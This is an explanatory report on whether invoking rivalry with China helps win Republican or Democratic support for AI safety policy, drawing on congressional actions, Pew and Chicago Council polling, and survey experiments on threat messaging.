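# Republicans, Democrats and the China argument for AI safety

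## What does it mean to argue for AI safety by pointing to China?

AI safety policy covers the laws and public programs meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including attacks carried out with AI's help and developers losing control of their systems. In the United States, AI safety advocates need votes from both parties. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, with at least 259 House seats and 56 of the Senate's 100, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But ending debate on most Senate bills takes 60 votes, and Donald Trump, a Republican, can veto bills that pass.

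Some advocates therefore look for arguments that appeal to Republicans, and China is an obvious candidate. A China argument cites rivalry with China, or a threat from it, as a reason for a position on AI. Supporters expect it to win over conservatives, who on average view China more harshly than progressives do. Critics, many of whom also want AI rules, reply that progressives hear xenophobia, hostility toward Asian Americans and militarism in it, and that technology and defense firms get most of the benefit. Both camps are predicting how Americans will react, so surveys, experiments and the record in Congress can show which is closer to right. Some terms need defining first, because people use "China" to argue for nearly opposite policies.

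### Racing China and denying China

In the race argument, the speaker claims that the United States must build AI faster than China and usually concludes that government should regulate it less. One example is the Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, a summary of a budget proposal from 2025, when Republicans ran the committee. It argues that whichever country leads in AI will shape the global order of this century, and that a patchwork of conflicting state laws would slow American companies and risk ceding the lead to China. The proposal offered states $500 million in federal money for AI deployment, and only states that took a share would have had to stop enforcing certain restrictions on AI for ten years. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025,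 to strip this moratorium from the budget bill, so citing China is not enough by itself to pass a proposal, even in a Republican Senate.

Trump has used the same argument in reply to a safety proposal. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The next day, a journalist asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. Trump conceded that some regulation was necessary, but said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

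The race argument holds only if three things are true. The leader must gain an advantage that the runner-up cannot easily overcome, safety rules must slow America enough to put its lead at risk, and China must keep going while America pauses. Someone who doubts any of these can accept that China is a dangerous rival and still favor strict rules.

The denial argument is that dangerous AI, or the ingredients for making it, must stay out of Chinese hands. The main ingredient is computing power, because developers train the most capable models on large numbers of specialized chips, many of them from the American company Nvidia. The standard denial policy is export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips and related technology abroad. In December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, said, "Don't send chips to China" (quoted in Eastland, *US Congress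 moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). She was promoting three bills that congressional leaders had agreed to attach to the annual defense bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell. Eastland reported that the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues, writing a few days earlier, described it as permanent. The Match Act would restrict sales of the machines that make chips, and the Chip Security Act would require some means of tracking exported chips.

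The same reasoning extends to model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training that determine how it behaves. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without paying to train it, so denial also gives a reason to make AI companies guard their systems against spies. At a House hearing in June 2025, a speaker called for "airtight export controls" and for securing American technology against authoritarian misuse, and added that this was not a matter of left or right (U.S. Congress, 2025).

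So the race argument usually supports fewer rules, while the denial argument supports specific rules that some American companies dislike. Eastland recounts that Nvidia led a lobbying effort in 2025 that got an earlier chip measure removed from the defense bill. But these rules are narrow. A ban on chip exports wouldn't help if American developers lost control of their own model, and it doesn't require anyone to test a model before release. A voter could support all three bills and oppose everything else AI safety advocates want.

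The safest way to classify a message is by the policy the speaker asks for, because the same wording can support opposite policies. In *Ricketts Highlights Efforts to Pass Year-round E15, Combat Communist China* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026), the Nebraska Republican warns that anything that hampers innovation will lose the AI race, while promoting two bills that would restrict what American firms may sell. In another message, Ricketts (2026) presented the Match Act as the way to make sure that America wins the race. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, drew the opposite conclusion from the same goal. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he takes winning to mean that the world runs on American technology, and he would rather Chinese AI ran on American chips than give China a reason to develop its own.

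### The strategic claim

The case for using China to win conservatives' support for AI safety is roughly that they distrust government regulation, but they also distrust China and generally accept a strong role for government in national security. A plain request for AI rules therefore starts at a disadvantage. If advocates present AI risk as partly a matter of Chinese theft or Chinese power, conservatives will treat it as a security issue, on which they are more willing to act. On this view, once they have acted on chips and model weights, they will take the rest of the AI safety agenda more seriously.

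Staff at AE Studio, an alignment research company, described their meetings with Republican policymakers in *Making a conservative case for alignment*, shortly after Trump's election victory in 2024. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. The staff first explained how little developers know about the inner workings of their models, then raised security weaknesses at the major AI companies and Chinese theft of intellectual property, which they said conveyed the urgency. They reported that appeals to American technological supremacy and national security were also well received. They linked China to the core worry about control by arguing that an AI that escapes its makers threatens American sovereignty just as much as one built in China, so a country gains very little by building powerful AI first without solving alignment.

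This is useful testimony from people who were there, but it is weak evidence that the China argument was what persuaded Republicans. The lawmakers and staffers heard it together with the technical explanation, the security problems, the theft and the appeal to national strength, from people who took care to come across as fellow conservatives. Nobody gave the same talk without China to another group of Republicans for comparison. AE Studio also had a financial interest, since, as its staff acknowledged, it does the kind of research they urged Congress to fund. They also assured conservatives that alignment does not require slowing progress, so Republicans who warmed to the pitch had agreed to spend money on safety research but not to restrain AI companies.

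The tactic has since moved into campaign advertising. Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* (February 2026) describes ads planned by Public First Action, an advocacy group with money from Anthropic, and an affiliated political committee. Ads for Ricketts would praise his support for keeping AI chips from adversaries such as China. Ads for Marsha Blackburn, a senator running for governor of Tennessee, would focus on children's online safety. Both are Republicans in conservative states, so the group evidently did not think that pointing to China was the only way to reach such voters, or always the best one.

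### The objection

One criticism of the China argument is that talk of a Chinese threat puts off progressives, so advocates may lose a progressive supporter for each conservative they gain. In *Why Do We Need AGI?*, Costigan expresses the suspicion behind this reaction, describing "China" as a convenient foil for Trump and for technology executives who want more money to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with human-level abilities across the board. Advocates who have spent years describing China as the danger would also find it awkward to defend Senator Bernie Sanders, a leading progressive. Transformer reports that conservatives attacked him for appearing on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI regulation.

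The other complaint is that people who come to fear Chinese AI may decide that America should hurry. Companies have used the race with China to argue against regulation since at least 2018, so an audience that hears "China" may well think of that argument unprompted. Politicians can even present the race argument as a concern for safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote, in a post that Transformer quotes, that the real threat to AI safety would be another country setting the global standard. Trump has extended the race argument to diplomacy, saying he saw little reason to work with Beijing on AI because America was leading, according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

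Advocates can answer that the denial argument avoids the second problem because it supports a specific restriction and leaves the pace of American development alone. That works only if listeners distinguish the two arguments, and it is far from clear that they do when Ricketts, a strong supporter of chip controls, combines them in a single interview. On the first complaint, Warren's support for the chip bills shows that at least one prominent progressive is comfortable with a denial message. But voters may react differently, since a senator knows what is in the bill and they may not.

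### Gaps, effects and how to measure them

The strategic claim depends on a treatment effect, which is the change in opinion that a message causes. Republicans are more hostile to China, but this doesn't settle the claim because it is a baseline gap, a difference between the parties' views before anyone shows them a message. The gap is in hawkishness, the preference for confrontation over cooperation in foreign policy.

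Suppose the two parties are equal in size, and 60% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats favor a certain AI safety law. Researchers then show each person one of three messages about China.

| Invented message | Republicans in favor | Democrats in favor | Gap between parties | Overall support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 50% |
| Message A | 68% | 48% | 20 points | 58% |
| Message B | 68% | 40% | 28 points | 54% |
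| Message C | 68% | 32% | 36 points | 50% |

Message A adds 8 points in each party, so it works equally well on both. Republicans remain 20 points more favorable, and someone who looked only at the final figures might wrongly conclude that the message works better on Republicans. Message B shows the pattern the strategic claim predicts. Message C shows the outcome critics fear, in which advocates gain Republicans but lose as many Democrats, leaving overall support unchanged. The Republican figures are identical for all three messages, so a test on Republicans alone could not tell them apart.

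A large partisan gap in baseline views of China does not make it likely that the China argument will move Republicans more. People who already have very negative views of China may have little room left to move, while those who have thought about it less might shift more. "Partisan asymmetry" can mean a difference in baseline views or a difference in response, and much confusion comes from treating evidence of one as proof of the other. The outcome measured also matters, because a message can raise fear of China by 10 points without changing support for AI rules.

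Researchers and campaigns mostly use three tools to study such messages. In a survey experiment, they randomly assign respondents to read a message, something neutral or nothing, then ask everyone the same questions. Because assignment is random, a difference in answers larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the message, at least for a single reading with no opposing argument. A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between two goals, such as strict AI rules or a lead over China. It shows which goal people rank higher when they cannot have both, but the question itself creates the conflict, and without random assignment it cannot show that mentioning China changed anyone's mind. In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial up or down to show their approval as they listen to a message. Campaigns can learn which phrases please or irritate the group, but the groups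 are small and usually have no comparison group, and people can like a line about China without changing their view of a law.

Comparing the parties is difficult even in a good survey experiment. An experiment might have 2,000 respondents, half from each party, and show message A to half of each party. The usual 95% margin of error on the effect within one party would be about 6 points, so an effect of 8 points would be distinguishable from zero. The margin on the *difference* between the two parties' effects would be about 8.5 points. The experiment could therefore miss a real difference of 8 points, and a finding of "no significant difference between the parties" may only mean that the sample was too small.

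The messenger can also affect how people respond. A partisan cue is information about which party or leader backs a claim, and people may judge the claim by that cue instead of its content. Republicans might react differently to "Don't send chips to China" if it came from Warren than if it came from Ricketts. An experiment that attaches a politician's name to its China message cannot separate the effect of the name from the effect of the message unless some respondents see the same message without a name.

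## How far apart are Republicans and Democrats on China?

Republicans are about three times as likely as Democrats to call China an enemy of the United States. But hostility has fallen in both parties since 2024, younger Republicans are much less hostile than older ones, and most Democrats regard China as a competitor rather than a friend. Majorities of both parties support restricting sales of advanced technology, the policy closest to the denial argument.

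### Enemy, competitor or partner

Since 2021, Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, has repeatedly asked Americans whether China is an enemy, a competitor or a partner of the United States. In its January 2026 survey of 8,512 adults, 44% of Republicans and 14% of Democrats answered "enemy" (Silver and Clancy 2026, *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years*). Pew groups independents with the party they lean toward. The table below gives both parties' answers since 2021.

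| Survey | Republicans who say "enemy" | Democrats who say "enemy" | Baseline gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2021 | 53% | 20% | 33 points |
| January 2022 | 52% | 22% | 30 points |
| Spring 2022 | 42% | 12% | 30 points |
| Spring 2023 | 53% | 27% | 26 points |
| Spring 2024 | 59% | 28% | 31 points |
| Spring 2025 | 45% | 22% | 23 points |
| January 2026 | 44% | 14% | 30 points |

Between spring 2024 and January 2026, the share fell by 15 points among Republicans and 14 among Democrats, so the gap barely changed. It narrowed temporarily because the Republican share fell first, dropping 14 points by spring 2025, shortly after Trump returned to the White House. The Republican share then barely changed while the Democratic share fell another 8 points. The two shares also fell together in early 2022, by 10 points each within a few months, leaving the gap at 30. Sampling error could explain a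 few points of change between surveys, but not a gap of at least 23 points in all seven.

The parties have moved apart in relative terms. Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to call China an enemy in 2024 and are about three times as likely now, because the Democratic share has halved while the Republican share has fallen by only a quarter.

Democrats have not become friendly to China, though. Silver and Clancy report that 72% of them call it a competitor, and even among those under age 50 only 15% call it a partner. In September 2026, Pew asked people to rate China from 0 (coldest) to 100 (warmest), with 50 as neutral. Democrats gave an average of 43 and Republicans 29 (Pew Research Center, *Americans’ views of China have warmed in recent years*, 2026). Among Democrats, 44% rated China below 50 and 26% above. Among Republicans, 68% rated it below 50 and 10% above, although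 the share giving it a 0 had fallen from 37% in 2021 to 19%.

The apparent size of the gap depends on the question. In March 2026, 34% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans had a favorable opinion of China. That 16-point gap was about half the gap on whether China is an enemy, but it was the widest on the favorability question in Pew's online surveys, which began in 2020. Pew's older telephone polls suggest that the partisan gap is not permanent. In 2005, Republicans were slightly *more* favorable to China than Democrats were (46% to 40%), and as late as 2018 the parties were only 3 points apart.

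Republicans and Democrats disagree much more about Trump than about China. In March 2026, 71% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats were confident that he could make good decisions about China policy. This 60-point gap is twice the gap on whether China is an enemy, so mentioning Trump in a message about China could be a strong partisan cue.

Most of these surveys predate Chinese president Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September 2026. Polls taken since then suggest that Americans are still wary. In YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026), a poll from November 20–23, 28% called China an enemy and 32% called it unfriendly, while 17% called it friendly and 4% an ally. In a November survey by the Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation and Institute, Americans still named China more often than any other country as the greatest threat to the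 United States, at 36%, compared with 21% for Russia and 13% for Iran, according to Daily Sabah's *Israel loses ground as US opposition to arms shipments surges* (2026). These are national totals, so they can't show whether the visit moved one party more than the other.

### Which Republicans are hostile

Republicans differ a lot by age, although the strategic claim treats conservatives as a single audience. Among Republicans aged 50 and older, 55% call China an enemy, compared with 32% of those under 50. The age gap among Democrats is only 8 points (18% to 10%). The two parties are 37 points apart among older Americans and 22 points apart among younger ones.

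Pew Research Center's *Republicans’ Views of Some Countries and International Organizations Differ Widely by Age* (2026) splits the younger group further. It found that 29% of Republicans under 35 call China an enemy, compared with 36% of those aged 35 to 49. Republicans under 35 are twice as likely to call China a competitor as an enemy. On the September rating scale, they gave China an average of 35, which is closer to the Democratic average of 43 than to the 23 that Republicans aged 50 and older gave. The subgroups are small, but the margins of error for the youngest and oldest Republicans don't overlap. Older Republicans have been the most likely to call China an enemy for several years.

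Republicans also differ by ideology. When Pew asked people in 2025 to name the country that poses the greatest threat to the United States, without offering a list, 58% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats named China. According to Pew Research Center's *Negative Views of China Have Softened Slightly Among Americans* (2025), 68% of conservative Republicans named China, compared with 45% of moderate and liberal Republicans, who were closer to Democrats than to the conservatives in their own party. Democrats most often named Russia (39%), and the share naming China differed only slightly between liberal Democrats (25%) and moderate and conservative ones (31%).

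Just over half of older Republicans already see China as an enemy, but about two-thirds of younger Republicans don't. These figures measure existing views, not how people respond when an advocate calls China an enemy. Still, an advocate who has met mostly older, conservative Republicans could easily overestimate how hostile the rest of the party is to China.

### Where the parties agree on policy

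A person can dislike China and still want to cooperate with it, so hawkishness has to be measured separately. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a foreign policy think tank, asks people to choose whether the United States should pursue friendly cooperation and engagement with China or actively work to limit the growth of its power. The Council counts people who lean toward a party as independents, so its partisan gaps are not directly comparable with Pew's.

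In July 2025, 66% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans chose cooperation with China, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025). The 33-point gap was the largest since the Council first asked the question in 2006. It came mainly from a 19-point rise in Democratic support for cooperation in a year.

Republicans then began to favor cooperation more too. In July 2026, 57% of all Americans chose cooperation with China and 40% chose limiting its power, according to Kafura (2026), *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*. Republican support for cooperation rose 10 points in a year to 43%, its highest level since 2019, according to Exame's *57% dos americanos defendem cooperação e diálogo com a China, aponta pesquisa* (2026). Among Democrats, 72% of liberals and 64% of moderates and conservatives chose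 cooperation. The figure for all Democrats must be between these two, so the party gap was between 21 and 29 points, smaller than the year before.

In Pew's September survey, 54% of adults still rated China coldly. Since that share and the 57% who chose cooperation add up to 111%, at least one American in ten probably holds both views.

Trump's most loyal supporters still favor containing China. Kafura finds that 63% of Republicans who identify with Trump's Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement want to limit China's power, while 57% of other Republicans prefer cooperation. MAGA supporters made up 61% of Republicans in that survey. These results fit poorly with the idea that Republicans simply take their view of China from Trump, who had been moving toward engagement since he met Xi in Beijing in May 2026.

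The parties differ much more on some policies than on others. The figures below come from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' July 2025 survey and from two polls it ran with NPR and the polling firm Ipsos in March and May 2026. The Council's *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026) reports the later results.

| Policy or goal | Year | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
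|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favor higher tariffs on Chinese goods | 2026 | 74% | 16% | 58 points |
| Favor limits on Chinese students | 2025 | 68% | 17% | 51 points |
| Call working with China on shared concerns "very important" | 2025 | 23% | 66% | 43 points |
| Favor large cuts in trade, even if consumers pay more | 2026 | 59% | 21% | 38 points |
| Call limiting China's global influence "very important" | 2025 | 58% | 31% | 27 points |
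| Favor banning sales of sensitive high-tech products to China | 2026 | 87% | 61% | 26 points |
| Call avoiding military conflict "very important" | 2025 | 58% | 71% | 13 points |
| Call keeping the US technological edge "very important" | 2025 | 68% | 57% | 11 points |
| Favor lower tariffs if China buys more US farm goods | 2026 | 70% | 77% | 7 points |

Republicans and Democrats differ most on tariffs and limits on students. Republicans are also 26 points more supportive of banning technology sales, but a clear majority of Democrats favor the ban too. MAGA and other Republicans agree on it, though they are 30 points apart on both tariffs and student limits. So of the hard-line policies in these surveys, the one closest to the chip bills in Congress has the broadest support. The wording of the question encourages that support, however, because it calls the products "sensitive" and doesn't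 mention the sales that American companies would lose.

Democratic support for the ban is also less secure than Republican support. It fell from 78% in 2024 to 56% in 2025, while Republican support held at 83%. The Council thinks Democrats may have been comfortable with a competitive approach under a Democratic president but less so with Trump's version of it. It also points to Democrats' worries about corruption and threats to democracy at home, and to the higher prices that followed Trump's tariffs. The timing fits these explanations, but the Council didn't test them against one another. If the first is right, the drop was partly a reaction to Trump, and Democrats could return to the policy under a different president. Their support was 61% in spring 2026, when the Trump administration had become more willing than its predecessor to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. That 5-point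 rise may be noise, because a poll of about 1,000 adults includes only a few hundred Democrats.

The row on America's technological edge matters most for the race argument. Keeping that edge was the Republicans' top goal for relations with China, and 57% of Democrats also called it very important, so most Democrats share the aim. But Democrats care more about avoiding a war and working with Beijing on shared problems, and only 23% of Republicans put great weight on such joint work. An AI safety proposal that relies on an agreement with China would therefore start with much more support among Democrats than among Republicans, whatever each side thinks of AI. The same division appears in a joint report by the Chicago Council and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published in December 2026. EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* (2026)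 describes agreement across parties on avoiding war, with Democrats favoring cooperation and Republicans wanting the United States to keep its advantage.

### What voters worry about

These party differences don't show which Chinese threats people have in mind. Third Way, a center-left think tank, polled 1,000 registered voters about this in May 2026. *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It* (Sagatelova and Guha, 2026) reports that voters put economic issues first: protecting jobs and supply chains, and cracking down on intellectual property theft and unfair trade. Strengthening military alliances in Asia and speaking out about human rights came last. Voters' top worries about the relationship with China were cyberattacks and economic dependence, while a possible invasion of Taiwan ranked low. In focus groups, participants talked about cyberattacks on power grids, banks and wireless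 networks, and hardly thought of cybersecurity as a matter of spying or classified systems.

The poll also found that 69% of voters wanted the government to work with China where the two countries' interests align, "rather than trying to stop China at every turn". Sagatelova and Guha say that majorities in both parties held this view, and that the overall share was more than double the share who said something similar in 2023. The figure probably overstates support for cooperation, since few people would choose to oppose anything "at every turn". Two months later, the Council's question offered a more moderate alternative, and 57% favored cooperation.

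Third Way, which wants Democrats to win elections, recommends that they be "consistently tough on China" on jobs and trade, partly because voters trust Republicans more, by 4 points, to manage the relationship. That advice goes beyond the poll results, but the results do suggest which versions of the denial argument connect with existing worries. Advocates who warn that China could steal AI models, or use AI to attack the power grid, touch on things that already trouble many voters. Those who warn about Chinese repression or the military balance in Asia would first have to persuade more voters to worry about these issues.

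## Do warnings about China move Republicans more than Democrats?

In experiments on foreign policy opinion, warnings about China have moved Republicans and Democrats in much the same direction. Republicans moved clearly more in only one experiment, in 2019, and only when the warning carried Trump's name. The researchers measured how the warnings changed opinion on military force, trade, science and surveillance, not on AI rules. The latest of the three main experiments dates from October 2023, before Democrats softened toward China.

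### A warning with Trump's name on it

Political scientists have long argued over whether a foreign enemy unites a divided country. Myrick (2021), in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?*, tested this in a survey experiment on 2,500 American adults in June 2019. One-fifth, the control group, read nothing. The others read a short summary of a real American intelligence assessment. It warned that the risk of conflict with China was greater than at any time since the Cold War, and described China's growing military and economic power, its spying on Americans and its ability to disrupt power grids with cyberattacks.

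Half of the readers learned that the report came from nonpartisan experts and saw its cover. The other half learned that it came from the Trump administration and saw a picture of Trump. Everyone who read the report wrote a few sentences about it. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that China poses a threat to the United States.

Without a warning, Democrats rated the danger from China at 4.2 on average and Republicans at 4.7. The experts' version cut this half-point gap to about a third of its size. Trump's version doubled it to about a full point, because Republicans became more worried while Democrats' views did not change. Trump's name also roughly doubled the gap on whether it would be acceptable to use military force against China, adding about nine percentage points. The experts' version did not narrow that gap.

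The simplest explanation is that Democrats discounted the same facts when they came from Trump. The estimates are rough, though, because the control group had only about 200 people from each party. The full sample was 2,019 people after Myrick left out independents who leaned toward neither party. A pilot study of 1,000 adults gave similar results.

The warnings also did little to reduce hostility between the parties. In the control group, people rated their own party 53 points higher than the other on a scale of 0 to 100. The warnings cut that difference by one to three points, which could easily be chance. Adding that China threatened democracy and human rights worldwide didn't help.

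### The same warning from Biden, Trump and experts

Yeung and Xu ran a new version of the experiment in September 2023, when Joe Biden was president, and reported it in *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?* They randomly assigned 3,335 Republicans and Democrats to four groups. One group read no warning. The other three read the same warning, credited to the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts. It said that China was building a world-class military, stealing information through its intelligence services and using subsidies and trade policy to help its companies. Intelligence reports under both presidents had made these claims, so the researchers could credit the warning to either administration without inventing anything.

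They thought Biden might be especially persuasive. Voters associate Democrats with a softer foreign policy, so both parties may find a warning about China more believable when it comes from a Democratic president.

Participants rated four policies on a five-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". Without a warning, Republicans were 0.4 to 0.5 points more supportive than Democrats of expanding military spending, restricting scientific exchange with China and reducing trade with it. The parties were about equally supportive of financial help for American companies in strategic industries such as energy and telecommunications. The table shows how many points each warning added, after adjusting for traits such as age, education and ideology. Yeung and Xu report the effect on Republicans and the difference between the parties, and the Democratic figures are the sum of the two.

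| Policy | Biden: Republicans | Biden: Democrats | Trump: Republicans | Trump: Democrats | Experts: Republicans | Experts: Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand military spending | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Restrict scientific exchange | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Reduce trade | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Support strategic industries | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.34 |

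All 24 estimates are positive, but the effects are modest. An increase of 0.2 equals one person in five moving up one step, for example from neutral to "somewhat support". Trump's warning did not reduce support among Democrats, and Biden's did not reduce it among Republicans. Of the three invented messages in the first section, the results look most like Message A, which raised support in both parties, and least like Message C, which raised it among Republicans and lowered it among Democrats.

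The 24 estimates are weaker evidence than 24 separate experiments would be, because Yeung and Xu compared every warning with the same control group and asked each person all four questions. If the Republicans in the control group happened to be slightly dovish, all 12 Republican estimates would be too high. Five of those 12 were also too small to distinguish from zero.

Averaged over the four policies, Trump's warning added 0.22 points among Republicans and 0.11 among Democrats. The experts' warning added 0.13 among Republicans and 0.26 among Democrats, and Biden's added 0.12 among Republicans and 0.20 among Democrats. These differences may be partly due to chance, but they don't fit well with the idea that warnings about China are especially persuasive to conservatives. AI safety advocates would usually like audiences to see them as nonpartisan experts, and the experts' warning seems to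 have moved Democrats more.

Yeung and Xu also surveyed 671 independents, whose support for the science, trade and industry policies shifted in the same direction as partisans' support. Their support for military spending did not appear to change. With fewer than 200 independents in each group, however, most of these results were indistinguishable from chance.

### Two borderline results

Yeung and Xu tested whether warnings drove the parties apart by subtracting each warning's effect on Republicans from its effect on Democrats. On the military, science and trade questions, where Republicans started out more hawkish, a negative difference means the gap widened. None of the 12 differences, covering three warnings and four policies, was both negative and statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold.

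Trump's warning on military spending came closest to showing a clear difference between the parties. It added 0.23 points among Republicans and 0.03 among Democrats, a difference of −0.20. If the warning had the same effect on both parties, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. With 12 comparisons, we should expect roughly one result that extreme by chance. Without the adjustment for personal traits, the difference also shrinks to −0.13, well within the range of chance. Still, Myrick's experiment had the same messenger and found a difference in the same direction, which is a reason not to dismiss the result.

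Only one difference between the parties passed the threshold after adjustment, and in that case Democrats moved more. Biden's warning raised Democratic support for restricting scientific exchange by 0.24 points more than Republican support. Democrats started out less supportive, so the parties moved closer together. Without the adjustment, the gap fell from 0.49 points to 0.20. The experts' warning also narrowed the gap on trade, by 0.26 points in the unadjusted figures, but this fell just short of the threshold after adjustment. Chance could explain one or two such findings in either direction.

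Yeung and Xu have good evidence that the parties moved in the same direction, but weaker evidence that they moved by the same amount. The margin of error on each difference between the parties is a little over 0.2 points, about as large as a typical effect in the table, so a warning could have moved one party twice as much as the other without the experiment detecting it.

### Tougher policies without greater fear

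The warnings increased support for tougher policies but did not make people more likely to agree that China is a threat. Yeung and Xu suspect a ceiling effect, meaning that people already agreed so strongly that the warnings couldn't push them much higher. Average agreement in their control group was 5.1 among Democrats and 5.7 among Republicans, up from 4.2 and 4.7 in Myrick's.

That can only be part of the explanation. On this scale, 5 means "somewhat agree", so Democrats had plenty of room to move up. Perhaps the warning reminded people of a danger they already believed in, just before they answered questions about how to respond. In that case, the effect might fade once they had other things on their minds. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because people answered right after reading and writing about the warning.

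Trump's warning split the parties in 2019 but not clearly in 2023. Yeung and Xu argue that this is because Americans had largely formed a bipartisan consensus on China by 2023, so a warning no longer prompted people to take their party's side. Some of the written comments fit this account. One strong Democrat had little trust in the Trump administration but found its report credible, and a strong Republican was surprised by how honest the Biden administration's report seemed.

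Despite the "consensus", the parties had not moved closer together. In the two control groups, the gap in perceived threat was 0.5 points in 2019 and 0.6 in 2023. Both parties had become more worried by similar amounts, with Democrats going from almost neutral to mild agreement. If consensus explains the result, it is probably because most Democrats already accepted the basic claim, not because they agreed with Republicans about how serious the threat was.

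Trump was also president in 2019 and out of office in 2023, so his name may have provoked Democrats less in the later experiment. The later warning replaced a point about cyberattacks with one about trade and subsidies. Yeung and Xu considered whether they had asked about less divisive policies, but the baseline gaps between the parties were similar in the two experiments. They also cite work by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand on 24 policy issues, in which partisans responded to persuasive messages about as much when told that their own party's leader disagreed. That suggests partisan cues don't always outweigh a message's content, even on domestic issues.

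### Party labels and government power

An experiment by bin Oslan (2025), in *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations*, deals with government powers closer to those that AI rules involve. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 3,281 adults in October 2023. Everyone read a warning with the same three points as Myrick's, credited at random to a nonpartisan, Democratic-leaning or Republican-leaning think tank. They then answered six questions about restrictions, three of them on social media and foreign software. Because every group read a warning, the experiment can measure the effect of the party label but not of the warning itself.

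The prediction was that people would accept more restrictions when the warning came from their own side, but the results were mixed. Across the whole sample, the label made no detectable difference. When bin Oslan split the sample by party, the label affected Republicans and Democrats differently in 3 of 12 comparisons:

- After reading the nonpartisan version, Republicans were 0.64 points more supportive than Democrats, on a seven-point scale, of a politician who wants to ban certain social media platforms. With the Democratic-leaning label, the gap fell to 0.20.
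- The Democratic-leaning label lowered Republican support for government inspection of social media content by about 0.4 points and barely affected Democrats.
- The Republican-leaning label made Republicans about 0.3 points *less* willing to let the president ignore the Supreme Court on national security, and Democrats slightly more willing.

The last result is odd if people simply follow their party. Bin Oslan suggests that any mention of a party reminded people that Biden held the White House, which made Republicans warier of giving the government power and Democrats less wary. Bin Oslan proposed this after the results were in, so it is a hypothesis that still needs testing. The think tank labels were also weak cues compared with a president's name.

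If the explanation is right, the parties' roles may have reversed now that Trump is president. Democrats might resist a China argument for new federal powers because the Trump administration would use them. Democratic support for banning technology sales to China dropped after Trump returned to office, which would fit that pattern. For AI safety advocates, the message would then matter less than which party's officials would enforce the rules.

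Party labels made no clear difference to views on immigration. After the nonpartisan version of the warning, Republicans supported limiting immigration from countries such as China about 1.4 points more than Democrats did, and the gap remained large whichever think tank issued the warning. None of these experiments measured hostility toward Asian Americans, so similar shifts in policy views can't show whether the critics' concern about xenophobia is justified.

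### What carries over to AI

These studies did not include questions about AI rules. The closest match to the denial argument is restricting scientific exchange, where the warnings moved Democrats at least as much as Republicans. The closest match to the race argument is financial support for strategic industries, which the warnings raised by 0.23 points among Republicans and 0.24 among Democrats, averaged over the three messengers. This was the most consistent gain in Yeung and Xu's experiment, but it is not very encouraging for AI safety advocates, since a voter who wants to subsidize American companies against China may not want to regulate them.

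Being hawkish on China clearly means favoring more military spending, but on AI a hawk could want either tighter controls or fewer rules. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), leaders of both parties accept that the United States must not lose the AI race, although Democrats add that well-designed rules can help innovation. A warning about China could therefore make both parties equally more hawkish and still lower support for AI safety rules.

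The consensus of 2023 may not have lasted either. Yeung and Xu caution that their findings may not apply where people still disagree about whether a threat exists. In 2025, 66% of Republicans but 44% of Democrats regarded China's rise as a threat, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs. Democrats who doubt that China is a threat might dismiss a warning from Trump, as they did in 2019. But they also have more room to become worried, so a warning from someone they trust might move them more now than it would have in 2023.

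Lin and Ralston (2026), in *The Elusive Consensus*, argue that commentators always overstated the consensus. In December 2022, they asked the public and foreign policy experts to rate, from 0 to 6, the threat to American interests from the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of infrastructure projects abroad. Republicans in the general public rated it only 0.28 points higher than Democrats did. Among people who had worked on security, trade or development in the Bush, Obama and first Trump administrations, the gap was 1.05 points. The question covers only one Chinese program, which many voters may know little about, but the difference is a reason for caution in applying the results of experiments on voters to officials. AE Studio's staff were talking to lawmakers and their aides, whose views may be further apart than voters' and harder to shift. Lin and Ralston also showed people reassuring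 statements from China's foreign minister. Some of the statements reassured think tank researchers and Republican experts, but none reassured the former policymakers as a group.

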